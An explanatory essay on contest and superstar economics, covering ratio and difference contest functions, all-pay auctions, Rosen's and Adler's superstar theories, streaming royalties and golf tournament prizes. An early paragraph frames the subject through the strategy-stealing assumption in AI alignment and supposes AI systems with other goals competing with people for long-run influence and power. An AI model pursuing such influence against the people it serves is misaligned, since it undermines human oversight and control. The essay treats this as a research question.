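# Superstar and rank-order payoffs: when small holders get nothing

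## Payoffs by share and payoffs by rank

In economics, a contest is a situation where several parties spend money, time or effort to win something, and each party's spending lowers the others' chances. Lobbyists, litigants, sports teams, armies and research laboratories all take part in contests. Much of the theory grew out of the study of rent-seeking, which means lobbying for a privilege such as a tariff or an exclusive licence instead of producing anything. The best-known formula in the field comes from a 1980 essay on rent-seeking by the economist Gordon Tullock. Economists have since applied it to advertising, patent races, election campaigns and war.

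An investor who owns 1% of a company receives 1% of its dividends, no matter how the other shares are divided. A firm with 1% of an industry's research budget has no such guarantee, because a rival may finish first and take the whole market. For any contest, the question is when a group with 1% of the resources can expect 1% of the result.

A small holder is a person, firm, state or group that controls a small fraction of the resources in a contest. An outcome is share-proportional if each participant's share of the total expected payoff equals its share of the resources. A participant's expected payoff is the average it would receive if the same contest could run many times. A payoff is rank-order if it depends on finishing place and not on the amount spent or the margin of victory.

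The question also matters in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that whatever one group can do to gain influence over the long-run future, another group of similar size can copy for a similar gain. He meant flexible influence, such as money or computing power, whose use its holder can decide later. If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources can expect to keep most of the influence, even against AI systems with other goals, and a group with 1% can expect to keep about 1%. People still debate how it might fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, has argued that good values may lose out over time to values that aim only at growth and power. The assumption also seems likely to fail in contests where the best or the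 first takes everything.

### Odds and prizes

It is tempting to conclude that a small holder must do badly wherever only the winner gets paid. That conclusion runs two things together. Resources determine the chance of finishing in each place, and these chances are the odds. The finishing place then determines the payoff, according to a prize schedule. The expected payoff combines the two:

expected payoff = (chance of first × first prize) + (chance of second × second prize) + …

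Suppose someone holds one of the hundred tickets in a raffle whose only prize is $1 million. The prize schedule is as unequal as it could be, since ninety-nine tickets pay nothing. But each ticket is equally likely to win, so the holder's expected payoff is $10,000, or 1% of the pot. The payoff is proportional to share on average, although the holder will almost certainly win nothing. Even after a hundred such raffles, the chance of never having won is about 37%. How much the average matters to the holder depends on the number of draws and on how they feel about risk.

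Winner-take-all contests other than raffles can also give each competitor a chance of winning proportional to its share of the entries. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a model of innovation by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which each firm pays for some number of experiments. Each experiment produces an idea whose value is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the firm with the best idea gets the whole patent. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that ran one of a hundred experiments has a 1% chance of the patent.

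The odds can also be against small holders while the prize schedule favors them. In one hypothetical race between two runners, the one with more resources always wins, and the prize money is split 70% for first place and 30% for second. A runner with 1% of the resources is certain to lose but still collects 30% of the money, which is 30 times their share of the resources.

A given chance of winning a whole prize has the same average payoff as a guaranteed share of that size, so the same formula can describe either. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, states that the formula's result can be a party's probability of winning an either-or competition or its proportion of a divisible prize. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) calls these "winner-take-all" and "share" contests, and gives public funds divided among lobbyists as an example of the latter.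 The two are interchangeable for a group that cares only about its average payoff, but not for one that must avoid ending with nothing.

### The ratio form and decisiveness

Economists call a formula that turns each participant's resources into its chance of winning a contest success function. Tullock's version, the ratio form, is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

where p_i is participant i's chance of winning, x_i is what it puts in, and the sum runs over all n participants. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, that is, how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning.

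At r = 1 the formula is the raffle, and each participant's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Reducing r helps the weak, until at r = 0 everyone has the same chance whatever they spend. The strong gain as r rises above 1, and as it grows without limit the largest contributor becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer observes that Frederick Lanchester's 1916 combat equations already had this extreme property, since the larger force, after adjusting for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

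The exponent r can be understood as reflecting how much luck matters. Suppose that each participant's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and that the best performance wins. Jia and colleagues explain that, with a suitable distribution for the random factor, this gives exactly the ratio form, with a low r when the factor varies a great deal and a high r when it varies little. When r is low, a weak performer on a good day often beats a strong performer on a bad one. A contest with a single prize can therefore have a low r, like a lottery, or a high r, like a weightlifting final.

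### The chances of a 1% holder

If a holder of 1% of the resources faces a single rival with the other 99%, and both commit everything they have, the holder wins 1% of the time at r = 1. At r = 0.5 the formula uses square roots, 1 against about 9.95, and the holder's chance rises to about 9%, nine times its share. At r = 2 it uses squares, 1 against 9,801, and the chance falls to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its share. The chance approaches zero as r grows without limit.

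A 40/60 split is much less sensitive to r. The smaller side wins 40% of the time at r = 1 and still wins about 31% at r = 2, where the squared shares are 1,600 and 3,600. An exponent of 2 nearly eliminates a 1% holder's chances but reduces a 40% holder's by less than a quarter. The 40% holder's chance becomes negligible only in a far more decisive contest; at r = 10 it is under 2%.

So far, one rival has held the other 99%. If that 99% is instead split among ninety-nine separate holders with 1% each, every term in the formula is equal, and each holder wins 1% of the time whether r is 0.5, 2 or any other value. This holds even in the limit, where a random draw settles the hundred-way tie.

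| Division of resources | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against one rival with 99% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1% against nine rivals with 11% each | 3.2% | 1% | 0.09% | 0 |
| 1% against ninety-nine rivals with 1% each | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% against 198 rivals with 0.5% each | 0.7% | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 40% against one rival with 60% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 0 |

The row with 198 rivals differs from the others because a holder of 1% is then the largest contestant. As the contest becomes more decisive, that holder wins more often, until it wins every time. Small holders are at risk in a decisive contest because of larger rivals.

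At r = 2, a participant's chance of winning exceeds its share if the share is larger than the Herfindahl index, and falls short if it is smaller. The index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, with each share written as a fraction. With a hundred equal holders, the index is 0.01 and everyone's chance equals their share. With a 1/99 split, it is about 0.98, so the small holder's chance is only about a hundredth of its share.

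Decisiveness also changes what small holders gain by joining forces. Take two holders of 1% each against a rival with 98%. At r = 1, their combined chance is 2% whether they pool or not. At r = 2, they have about 0.01% each separately and about 0.04% together, so pooling doubles their combined chance. Hirshleifer worked out where these increasing returns stop in a two-sided contest. At r = 2, each extra unit adds more to a side's chance of winning than the last until that side has about 58% of its opponent's resources, and after that each adds less. When r is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start, so small holders have no such reason to merge.

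### The difference form

The ratio form is not the only reasonable choice. Hirshleifer's main purpose in 1989 was to propose an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two sides, not on the ratio. For two sides it is

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x_2 − x_1)))

and for any number of participants, p_i is e^(k·x_i) divided by the sum of the same expression over everyone. Economists call this the difference form or logit form. The constant k does the work that r does in the ratio form, and it has an equally natural origin in luck: if performance is effort plus a random shock of a particular kind, in place of effort times a random factor, the logit form follows. It is in current use. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competition between AI laboratories by dividing a commercial prize through a logit contest over the dates at which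 they reach a given capability.

Hirshleifer objected that under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything at all. He also thought its curve was steepest in the wrong place for warfare, where the biggest gain comes from moving from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. In the difference form, the curve is steepest at equality, and a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning. With k = 0.04 and an opponent who commits 100 units, that chance is a little under 2%. He suggested that the ratio form suits clashes under idealised conditions (a uniform battlefield, full information, weapons that do not lose effectiveness), while the difference form suits wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires.

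With 1 unit against 99, the 1% holder wins about 12% of the time at k = 0.02 and about 2% at k = 0.04. With 40 units against 60, the smaller side wins about 40% and 31% of the time. So at k = 0.02, a 40% holder's chance of winning is close to its share, but a 1% holder's chance is about twelve times its share. No single value of k makes the odds proportional for every split, whereas r = 1 does.

Doubling everyone's resources changes nobody's chances in the ratio form, but it does in the difference form, because the gap doubles too. If the contest grows from 1 unit against 99 to 2 against 198, the smaller side still has 1% of the total, but at k = 0.04 its chance in the difference form drops from about 2% to about 0.04%. Adding 100 units to each side of the original contest, for 101 against 199, leaves the chances in the difference form unchanged, while the ratio form at r = 1 raises the smaller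 side's chance from 1% to about 34%. If chances depend on the gap, keeping a constant fraction of a growing total is not enough to keep a constant chance.

### The all-pay contest

All the examples so far treat participants' resources as fixed. In most real contests, participants choose how much to spend, and losers do not get their spending back. The extreme case is the all-pay contest, in which everyone forfeits what they spend and only the highest spender wins the prize. The ratio form approaches this contest as r grows without bound, and the difference form does so as k grows without bound. Economists have used the all-pay contest to model lobbying, research races, political campaigns and competition for promotion.

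Suppose two contestants compete for one prize, which is worth 60 to the stronger and 40 to the weaker. As Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, this gap can represent a difference in ability as well as a difference in how much each wants the prize. A contestant who needs one and a half times as much money to produce the same effort behaves like one who values the prize at two thirds as much. In this setting the weaker contestant's expected net payoff is zero. Arye Hillman and John Riley first formulated the result for unequal contestants, and Baye and colleagues described all the possible equilibria (situations in which no contestant can do better by changing its own strategy).

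The weaker contestant will never bid more than 40, because it would then lose money even if it won. The stronger one can therefore bid slightly above 40, win for sure and keep almost 20. Its expected payoff in equilibrium must be at least that much.

However, no pair of fixed bids is stable. If the weaker side stayed out, the stronger would cut its bid to almost nothing, and the weaker could then win with a small bid. If both bid, the loser would do better to bid nothing or slightly outbid the winner. In equilibrium, both therefore choose their bids at random, with bids ranging from zero to 40. A contestant will mix several bids only if they are equally good on average, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones.

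When the stronger side bids close to zero, it must still earn at least 20 on average, which is possible only if the weaker side quite often bids zero. Because the stronger side almost always bids something, the weaker side wins nothing and pays nothing when it bids zero, so its payoff from that bid is zero. All the bids the weaker side uses are equally good, so its average payoff from each of them is also zero.

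In equilibrium, the weaker side stays out a third of the time and otherwise picks a bid at random between 0 and 40. The stronger side always picks a bid at random between 0 and 40. A bid of 10 by the weaker side wins a quarter of the time, which is worth 10 on average, equal to the bid. Overall, the weaker side wins one contest in three and breaks even, with spending and winnings both averaging about 13.3, while the stronger side nets 20 on average.

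At r = 1, each of the same two contestants has a best fixed amount to spend, 14.4 for the stronger and 9.6 for the weaker, and they win 60% and 40% of the time. After costs, the stronger gains 21.6 on average and the weaker 6.4. When the contest becomes all-pay, the weaker side's chance of winning falls only from 40% to 33%, but its average net gain falls to zero, so a small holder's win rate reflects little of what it loses.

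The weaker contestant's expected payoff of zero is net of costs, so on average it ends no worse off than if it had stayed out. That may be tolerable for a lobbying firm, because the money it does not spend keeps its value elsewhere. A group cannot fall back on its unspent resources in the same way if they are worth little outside the contest, or if its rival can use the prize to seize them.

Adding contestants does not help the weak. If the valuations are all different, only the two strongest contestants bid, and only the strongest expects to gain. This fits a pattern that Hillman and Riley (1989) set out to explain in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, in which few parties actively compete for political favours and those that do spend little relative to what the favours are worth. If a hundred identical contestants all play the same strategy, each wins 1% of the time, as in the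 table. Baye and colleagues show that their bids add up on average to the full value of the prize, so none of them expects to gain. Adding prizes helps, but only contestants near the top. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* restates the known result that with several identical prizes, the number of contestants who can expect a gain equals the number of prizes.

These results do not seem to depend on the unrealistic assumption that the slightest advantage always wins. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which a contest with a little luck in it has the same payoffs as the all-pay auction in every equilibrium. A related working paper by Ewerhart shows that once a contest is decisive enough, competition eliminates the gains of all participants except at most one.

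The difference form gives a similar result in a different way. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k = 0.04. The stronger side spends about 66. The weaker spends nothing but still has a chance, or a share, of nearly 7%, which is worth 6.7 to it. The loser keeps this much because the victory is imperfect, and the amount shrinks as k rises. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* extends the analysis to many unequal contestants. With moderate or high noise, at most one of them makes any effort, and as the noise vanishes, the game comes to resemble the all-pay contest.

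In the ratio form, when two equal contestants compete for a prize worth 100 to each, each spends 25 times r in equilibrium and wins half the time. At r = 1 they spend 25 apiece and keep 25 on average. At r = 1.5 they spend 37.5 and keep 12.5. At r = 2 they spend 50 and keep nothing, even though the outcome is still far from certain.

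## Music and television: markets with superstars

Musicians and actors compete for audiences, and a few earn far more than the rest. Economists call these superstar markets, where small differences in quality produce large differences in earnings because the best seller can serve many buyers at once. The earnings come from audiences who choose what to hear and watch, whereas the prize in an all-pay contest exists before anyone bids for it.

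The standard explanation comes from Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. Rosen had noticed that first-rank performers earn much more than second-rank ones, although most listeners would struggle to hear more than a minor difference between them (Clement 2002, *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*). His explanation has two parts, one about buyers and one about sellers.

### Why price rises faster than quality

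A concert costs the buyer the price of the ticket, p, plus the value of the evening, s, which is the same whoever is singing. Suppose buyers care about the total quality they hear, so that two concerts of quality 1 are worth the same as one concert of quality 2. Then a unit of quality costs them (p + s)/z, where z is the quality of the singer. If one singer offered quality more cheaply than the others, buyers would flock to her until prices adjusted. In equilibrium every singer who sells tickets must therefore offer the same cost per unit of quality, v:

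(p + s) / z = v, which gives p = vz − s

With v = 10 and s = 4, a singer of quality 1 charges 6 and a singer of quality 1.1 charges 7. The buyer's full cost rises from 10 to 11, in line with quality. But the evening costs 4 in both cases, so the whole increase goes to the better singer, who charges about 17% more for 10% higher quality.

By the same arithmetic, a singer of quality 0.5 can charge only 1, a sixth of what a singer twice as good charges. To hear one unit of quality from such singers, the buyer must give up two evenings worth 8 in total, which leaves only 2 for the two tickets. A singer of quality below 0.4 cannot sell a ticket at any price above zero.

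### Why the best seller serves so many

A price 17% higher does not make anyone a superstar. The rest depends on what it costs a singer to reach more buyers.

Suppose first that this cost is quadratic, meaning it rises with the square of the number of buyers. Each extra buyer costs noticeably more to reach than the last, so a singer sells tickets until reaching the next buyer would cost as much as the ticket price. The better singer sells about 17% more tickets at a price about 17% higher, and after costs she earns 36% more.

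If total cost instead rises as the number of buyers to the power 1.1, which is closer to the economics of a recording, the cost of one more buyer barely increases with scale. The better singer's audience then has to be about 4.7 times as large as the other singer's before that cost reaches her higher price. She earns about 5.5 times as much, though she is only 10% better.

Changing one assumption at a time separates the two effects. In this table, v stays at 10, and each entry gives the better singer's earnings relative to the other's.

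| Cost of reaching more buyers | No time cost (s = 0) | Time cost (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same fixed audience | 10% more | 17% more |
| Cost rises as output squared | 21% more | 36% more |
| Cost rises as output to the power 1.1 | 2.9 times as much | 5.5 times as much |

The low cost of expanding output explains most of the gap in earnings. It produces a large gap even if buyers' time has no value, whereas the value of their time adds only a few percentage points on its own. In general, if cost rises as output to the power a, earnings rise as price to the power a/(a − 1). This exponent is 2 for quadratic costs and 11 when a is 1.1, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1.

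This exponent plays the same role as r in the ratio form. If all singers face the same costs, the market divides money among them the way that formula divides chances, with price in place of effort. A singer of quality 0.5 earns one thirty-sixth as much as a singer of quality 1 under quadratic costs, and about one 360-millionth as much under a cost exponent of 1.1.

The calculation so far keeps v fixed, but v is a market price that falls when new technology lets all singers reach more people. If v fell from 10 to 5, the two singers would charge 1 and 1.5, so the better one's price premium would grow from 17% to 50%. A singer of quality 0.7, who used to charge 3, would have to leave the market. Clement describes a related argument by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, in which cheaper copying first raises the wages of all entertainers and later crowds out the least efficient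 ones.

### What second place earns

In Rosen's model, earnings depend on quality and market size rather than rank, so a near-perfect substitute for the star earns nearly as much as she does. Even when the cost exponent is 1.1, a singer of quality 1.09 charges 6.9 and earns about 85% as much as one of quality 1.1. In professional golf, by contrast, the organisers fix the second prize in advance, however close the finish.

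This changes if copying costs nothing, because one seller can then supply everybody. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, illustrates this with an example adapted from Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two identical consumers would each pay up to $1 to hear artist A and up to $2 to hear artist B. Without copying, each artist serves one consumer, so A earns $1 and B earns $2. With free copying, B could serve both, but if she charged $1.50, A could take both customers by charging 25 cents. B can therefore charge at most $1, and she earns $2, as before.

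B gains nothing from the new technology, but A's income falls from $1 to zero. Consumers gain because each now hears B for $1 less than they would have been willing to pay. With a million consumers instead of two, B would earn $1 million, which is the $1 gap in quality multiplied by the size of the market. If the gap were only one cent, B would earn $10,000 and A would still earn nothing. Adler points out that when several artists share the top level of talent in this setting, one of them serves the whole market but is poor.

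A more recent form of the theory, which economists call the assignment model, allows for stages of different sizes. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor 2026) presents it as a problem of matching people to firms: the best performer goes to the largest stage, the second best to the next largest, and so on. Each performer's pay is limited because the theatre could hire the next best instead. Suppose audiences would pay $5, $5.50 and $6 a seat to see three performers, and the theatres hold 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people. The largest theatre would pay up to $5,000 a night more for the best performer than for the second best. The middle theatre would pay at most $500 more for the second best than for the third, although the difference in quality is the same. If audiences would pay $5.99 to see the second-best performer, the star's premium would be at most $100.

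### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Moshe Adler offered a different account in 1985. He argued that many artists have enough talent to be stars, and that stars exist because audiences want to consume the same art as other people. People enjoy music more as they learn more about it, and economists call this accumulated knowledge consumption capital. Listeners build it by hearing the music, reading about it and talking about it with friends. Reading and talking about an artist are much easier if the artist is already popular.

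The process can begin by chance. Listeners pick at random from a group of equally talented artists, and one artist ends up with slightly more followers. That makes her a little more rewarding to follow, so some of the others' followers switch to her, and her lead keeps growing. Artists also try to create such a lead, using tactics such as buying copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list or paying disc jockeys to play their records. Once a star has emerged, listeners tend to conclude that she was better all along, because they have learned to appreciate her work and not that of her rivals.

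The two theories differ on what a rival can achieve by copying the star. In Rosen's model, a singer who matches the star's quality and charges slightly less can take the market. In Adler's, she cannot win the star's audience even at a lower price, because she lacks the star's popularity. Adler's result is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because a group could copy everything a star did and still lack the star's head start. Before anyone has a lead, though, a hundred equally talented beginners would each have a 1% chance of stardom, as in the raffle.

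Borghans and Groot objected that would-be stars would compete away the rewards by spending heavily on promotion. Adler replied that each candidate will spend no more than her expected winnings, which are small if there are many candidates. If stardom is worth $10 million and a hundred equal candidates each spend $100,000, the average gain is zero, as in the all-pay contest among identical bidders, but the winner still keeps $9.9 million while the other ninety-nine lose their money.

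Glenn MacDonald's 1988 model of rising stars defines talent as the probability that a performance will be good, which audiences can judge only from an artist's record. Artists who perform badly drop out. The survivors charge more and play to larger audiences, while an equally reliable newcomer has to build up a record before she can do the same.

The evidence Adler reviews does not settle how far talent explains success. William Hamlen found that singers with better voices, measured by harmonic content, sold more records, but that voices differed far more than sales did, the opposite of what Rosen's theory predicts. Günther Schulze doubts that harmonic content is the right measure of quality for rock or folk singers. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that the distribution of success among artists fits a snowballing process in which past sales attract new ones, but Schulze replied that buyers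 who choose by talent could produce the same pattern.

Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found stronger evidence in the Queen Elizabeth piano competition. The organisers assign the order of performance at random, yet the order affects the results, and pianists who do well go on to have more successful careers. Some of that success must therefore come from luck. Talent may still matter, especially since all the entrants are already strong pianists, but the study supports Adler's claim that an arbitrary early advantage can last.

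### What television did to entertainers

In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) used the spread of American television stations in the 1940s and 1950s to test directly what happens when it becomes cheaper to reach an audience. Before television, successful entertainers typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and television gave them audiences roughly ten times as large.

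Relayed television pictures were poor in the early years, so stations mostly filmed live and close to their antennas. A new station therefore gave local performers a larger audience, while performers in areas without a station kept the audience they had. Koenig compared 722 local labour markets before and after stations opened, using census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers. The government ranked places for licences by characteristics such as population, so it is unlikely that stations simply followed local booms in entertainment.

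About 4% of entertainers earned wages in the top 1% of all American wages, which in 1950 meant about $8,000 a year. A local television station doubled that share, adding 4 percentage points. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about 50%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Gains were smaller still between the 90th and 95th. The number of entertainers between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share in low-paid work increased.

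Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal. Many of those places had no station of their own, so their performers lost audiences to television without getting a chance to appear on it. The margin of error is wide, so the true loss could be anywhere from close to nothing to more than a fifth.

Two historical events make the findings more convincing. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Koenig found no change in top earnings in the places that had been next in line for a licence. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, filming moved to national centres, and by 1970 the places with early stations looked no different from the rest.

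One local star was Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on the Los Angeles station KTLA. He tried and failed to become famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings. Rosen's theory can explain this even if his playing never got worse, because he had been among the best in a local market that then became national.

The census does not record exact wages at the top, so the study shows how many entertainers crossed a threshold but not how rich the biggest stars became. It also does not settle the dispute between Rosen and Adler. Koenig traced people listed as television stars in 1950 back to the 1940 census and found that about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners. They may have been the most talented or already popular, and television producers openly set out to hire established stars.

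In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig explained that the superstar effect disappears if two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one, as they can in many jobs but not in comedy. Small holders in a superstar market therefore cannot catch up by joining forces. Two weak comedians, for example, can pool their money but not their quality. In the ratio form, small holders can catch up by joining forces when r is above 1.

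### Streaming royalties in 2025

Streaming has made the cost of reaching one more listener almost zero. Spotify (2026) reports that it paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025. *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) gives Spotify's count of artists at each royalty level. These figures include songwriting royalties and are counted before labels, distributors and publishers take their share. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track.

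| Royalties generated in 2025 | Number of artists | Share of uploaders |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | 303,200 | 2.3% |
| More than $10,000 | 81,100 | 0.62% |
| More than $100,000 | 13,800 | 0.11% |
| More than $1 million | 1,540 | 0.012% |
| More than $5 million | 230 | 0.002% |
| More than $10 million | 80 | 0.0006% |

If each of the top 1,540 artists had generated only the minimum for their level, their total would still have been almost $2.9 billion, about a quarter of all the money generated, so their real share must be higher. But most uploaders are not trying to make a living from music, and nearly 8 million of them have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify estimates that about 250,000 artists are professionals or aspiring professionals, and almost a third of them generated more than $10,000.

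Apart from a minimum that excludes the smallest holders, the inequality in Spotify royalties comes from what people choose to play, not from the payment formula. Above the minimum, royalties are close to proportional to listening. Spotify says an artist who gets 1% of the streams of 1% of listeners generates about $1 million a year, which is roughly one ten-thousandth of the money for one ten-thousandth of the streams. According to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*, music with fewer than 1,000 streams a year earns nothing, and the money goes to artists with more. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so a newcomer cannot win them over by charging less than a star, as she could in Rosen's model.

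Spotify's *The Takeaways* disputes that a small number of superstars take most of the money, because independent artists and labels generated about half of royalties. This is weak evidence, since superstars can also release music independently. Its growth figures are more useful. Over five years, the royalties of the artist ranked 100,000th grew more than three times as fast as those of the artist ranked tenth. But the 100,000th artist still generated only about $7,300 in 2025, and the number of artists generating more than $10 million has risen from 10 to 80 since 2017.

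More than 80% of the artists who generated over $1 million never had a song in Spotify's daily global top 50. A singer with a loyal following in one language or genre can succeed without being better than the global star, as long as her fans do not regard the star as a substitute. If listeners all ranked music on one scale of quality, as in Rosen's model, and extra copies cost nothing, the best artist would have the whole market.

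## Professional golf: prizes fixed by finishing place

The organisers of a golf tournament fix the prize for each finishing place in advance, so a golfer who wins by ten strokes gets the same prize as one who wins by one. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) gives the standard model of such tournaments. It was published in the same year as Rosen's article on superstars.

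Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen wanted to explain why a vice-president's pay may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills have not tripled. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize. It may exceed the value she adds as president, but the hope of winning it makes everyone below her work harder for years.

### Effort, luck and the prize gap

In the model, two contestants each choose how much effort to make, and each one's output is effort plus luck:

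q = μ + ε

Here μ is effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. The contestant with the larger output receives the prize W₁ and the other receives W₂. Effort costs C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

Extra effort changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have been very close. Suppose both contestants make the same effort, so that luck alone decides. Let g(0) be the density at zero of the difference between their luck, which measures how often their luck comes out almost equal. One more small unit of effort then raises a contestant's chance of winning by g(0). Winning instead of losing is worth W₁ − W₂, so the extra unit is worth the product of the two. Each contestant adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

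(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

C′(μ) is the marginal cost of effort, the cost of one more unit. The prizes enter the condition only through the gap between them, so adding $1,000 to both would attract more entrants but would not make anyone try harder.

For example, suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, and effort costs half its square, so that the marginal cost equals the effort itself. If each contestant's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, g(0) is about 0.056 and both choose an effort of about 5.6. If the standard deviation rises to 10, their effort halves, because luck more often outweighs effort. The organiser can restore the original effort by doubling the prize gap.

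When luck plays too small a part, the model has no equilibrium with fixed efforts, much as in the all-pay contest. At a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an effort of 28, which would cost each contestant about 400 for an even chance of winning 100. Nobody would accept that. Lazear and Rosen conclude that tournaments are feasible only when chance is a significant factor.

Organisers have two main reasons to pay by rank. First, ranking cancels out luck that affects everyone equally. In golf, strong wind raises the whole field's scores, so a fixed rate per stroke would lower players' pay because of the weather. Second, it is often easier to see which of two managers is better than to measure how much each contributes, though this hardly applies to golf, where scores are public.

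Lazear and Rosen show that when two equal contestants care only about their average payoff, paying them by rank with the right prize gap leads to the same effort and average pay as paying for each unit of output. The only difference is that paying by rank adds a fair bet between them.

### How luck protects the weaker player

The weaker of two contestants can still win by being luckier. Their chance of winning depends on how far behind they are compared with the spread in luck. The unit in this table is the standard deviation of the difference between the two players' luck, which is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of each player's own luck.

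| How far behind the weaker player is | Weaker player's chance of winning | Value of extra effort, compared with an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 100% |
| One standard deviation | 16% | 61% |
| Two standard deviations | 2% | 14% |
| Three standard deviations | 0.1% | 1% |

The chance of winning depends on the gap between the two players, as in Hirshleifer's difference form, and it changes fastest when they are evenly matched. The last column applies to both players. When the gap is three standard deviations, the weaker player gains almost nothing by trying harder, and the stronger one is almost certain to win without extra effort.

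How much luck affects the result depends partly on the length of the contest, which the organisers set. Suppose a golfer beats a slightly better one in 31% of single rounds, which puts her expected score half a standard deviation behind, measured against the luck in one round. Over four rounds her expected deficit is four times as large, but the spread in luck only doubles, because good and bad rounds partly cancel. She is now one standard deviation behind and wins 16% of the time. Her chance falls to 2% over sixteen rounds and to 0.1% over thirty-six, the length of nine tournaments. The gap in skill stays the same, but a longer contest ranks the players more precisely and leaves the weaker one less chance of winning by luck.

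Organisers can also help weaker players directly with handicaps, which take strokes off their scores. Amateur golfers often play with handicaps, but professional tournaments give none. Lazear and Rosen calculated that if firms competed for contestants whose abilities were known and only slightly different, the handicap would settle at half the gap in ability, so the stronger player would keep an edge.

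### The prizes on the PGA Tour

The PGA Tour runs the leading men's professional tournaments in the United States. The PGA Tour's *Purse breakdown* (2026) shows how the Valero Texas Open divided its purse of $9.8 million.

| Finishing place | Share of the purse | Prize | Gap to the next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18% | $1,764,000 | $695,800 |
| 2nd | 10.9% | $1,068,200 | $392,000 |
| 3rd | 6.9% | $676,200 | $196,000 |
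| 10th | 2.7% | $267,050 | $19,600 |
| 30th | 0.69% | $67,130 | $2,940 |
| 64th | 0.22% | $21,266 | $196 |

According to Golf News Net's *Every 2025 PGA Tour event purse and winner's share* (2025), the winner takes 18% of the purse at most events. The top ten finishers together take about 61%. First prize on the PGA Tour is about 1.65 times second prize, compared with about three times under a formula that Francis Galton proposed in 1902, which Lazear and Rosen mention.

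In the model, the difference in prize money between places motivates people. A golfer fighting for the lead on the last day can gain almost $700,000 by moving up one place, while a golfer in 64th loses only $196 by dropping one.

Most tournaments also have a cut, which eliminates the lower part of the field after two of the four rounds with no prize money. If exactly 65 players make the cut, the 65th earns about $21,000 and the 66th earns nothing. That gap is over a hundred times as large as the gaps between the places just above it, so a weak player gains far more by making the cut than by climbing a few places afterwards.

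Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, estimate that roughly half of the entrants in an average golf tournament receive a prize. By contrast, in the years they studied, the winner of a World Cup ski race took 30% to 35% of the purse, and usually only the first ten of as many as 80 starters earned anything.

Golf News Net lists a 2026 tournament with 156 players and a purse of $9.2 million. If all the players were equally good, each could expect about $59,000, or 1/156 of the money, as in the raffle. Golfers differ in skill, but over four rounds luck still gives many of them a chance at the larger prizes.

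Some players never get that chance because they cannot enter. Lazear and Rosen also predicted this. In their model, weaker workers want to join the strongest league for its better prizes, so the league has to admit people on their past record. PGA Tour's *Signature Events* describes eight such tournaments in 2025, each with a purse of $20 million. They admitted the previous season's top 50 players, golfers who had done well recently, and a few invited by sponsors. Five had no cut, so every player who completed the tournament could expect a cheque. The other three had a cut and gave the winner 20% of the purse.

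### Bigger prizes and better scores

Each place pays a percentage of the purse, so a larger purse widens the gaps between prizes. The model predicts that players will then try harder and score better. Ronald Ehrenberg and Michael Bognanno tested this prediction on golfers in 1990. Babington and colleagues cite their work among several studies in which wider gaps between prizes led to better performance.

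A test of whether larger purses make golfers try harder has to separate effort from everything else that changes with the purse. Richer tournaments attract better players, which would improve scores even if nobody tried harder. They may also use more difficult courses, which would hide a real improvement. Research on how golfers respond to a dominant rival has the same problem.

### Playing against Tiger Woods

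Around 2000, Tiger Woods was far better than his competitors. Connolly and Rendleman (2009), in *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour*, calculated that by playing at his own average level in 2000, he could have won some tournaments and would have finished no worse than fourth in any he entered. No other player in their data came close to that. If a large gap in skill makes extra effort less worthwhile, his rivals should have played worse when he was in the field.

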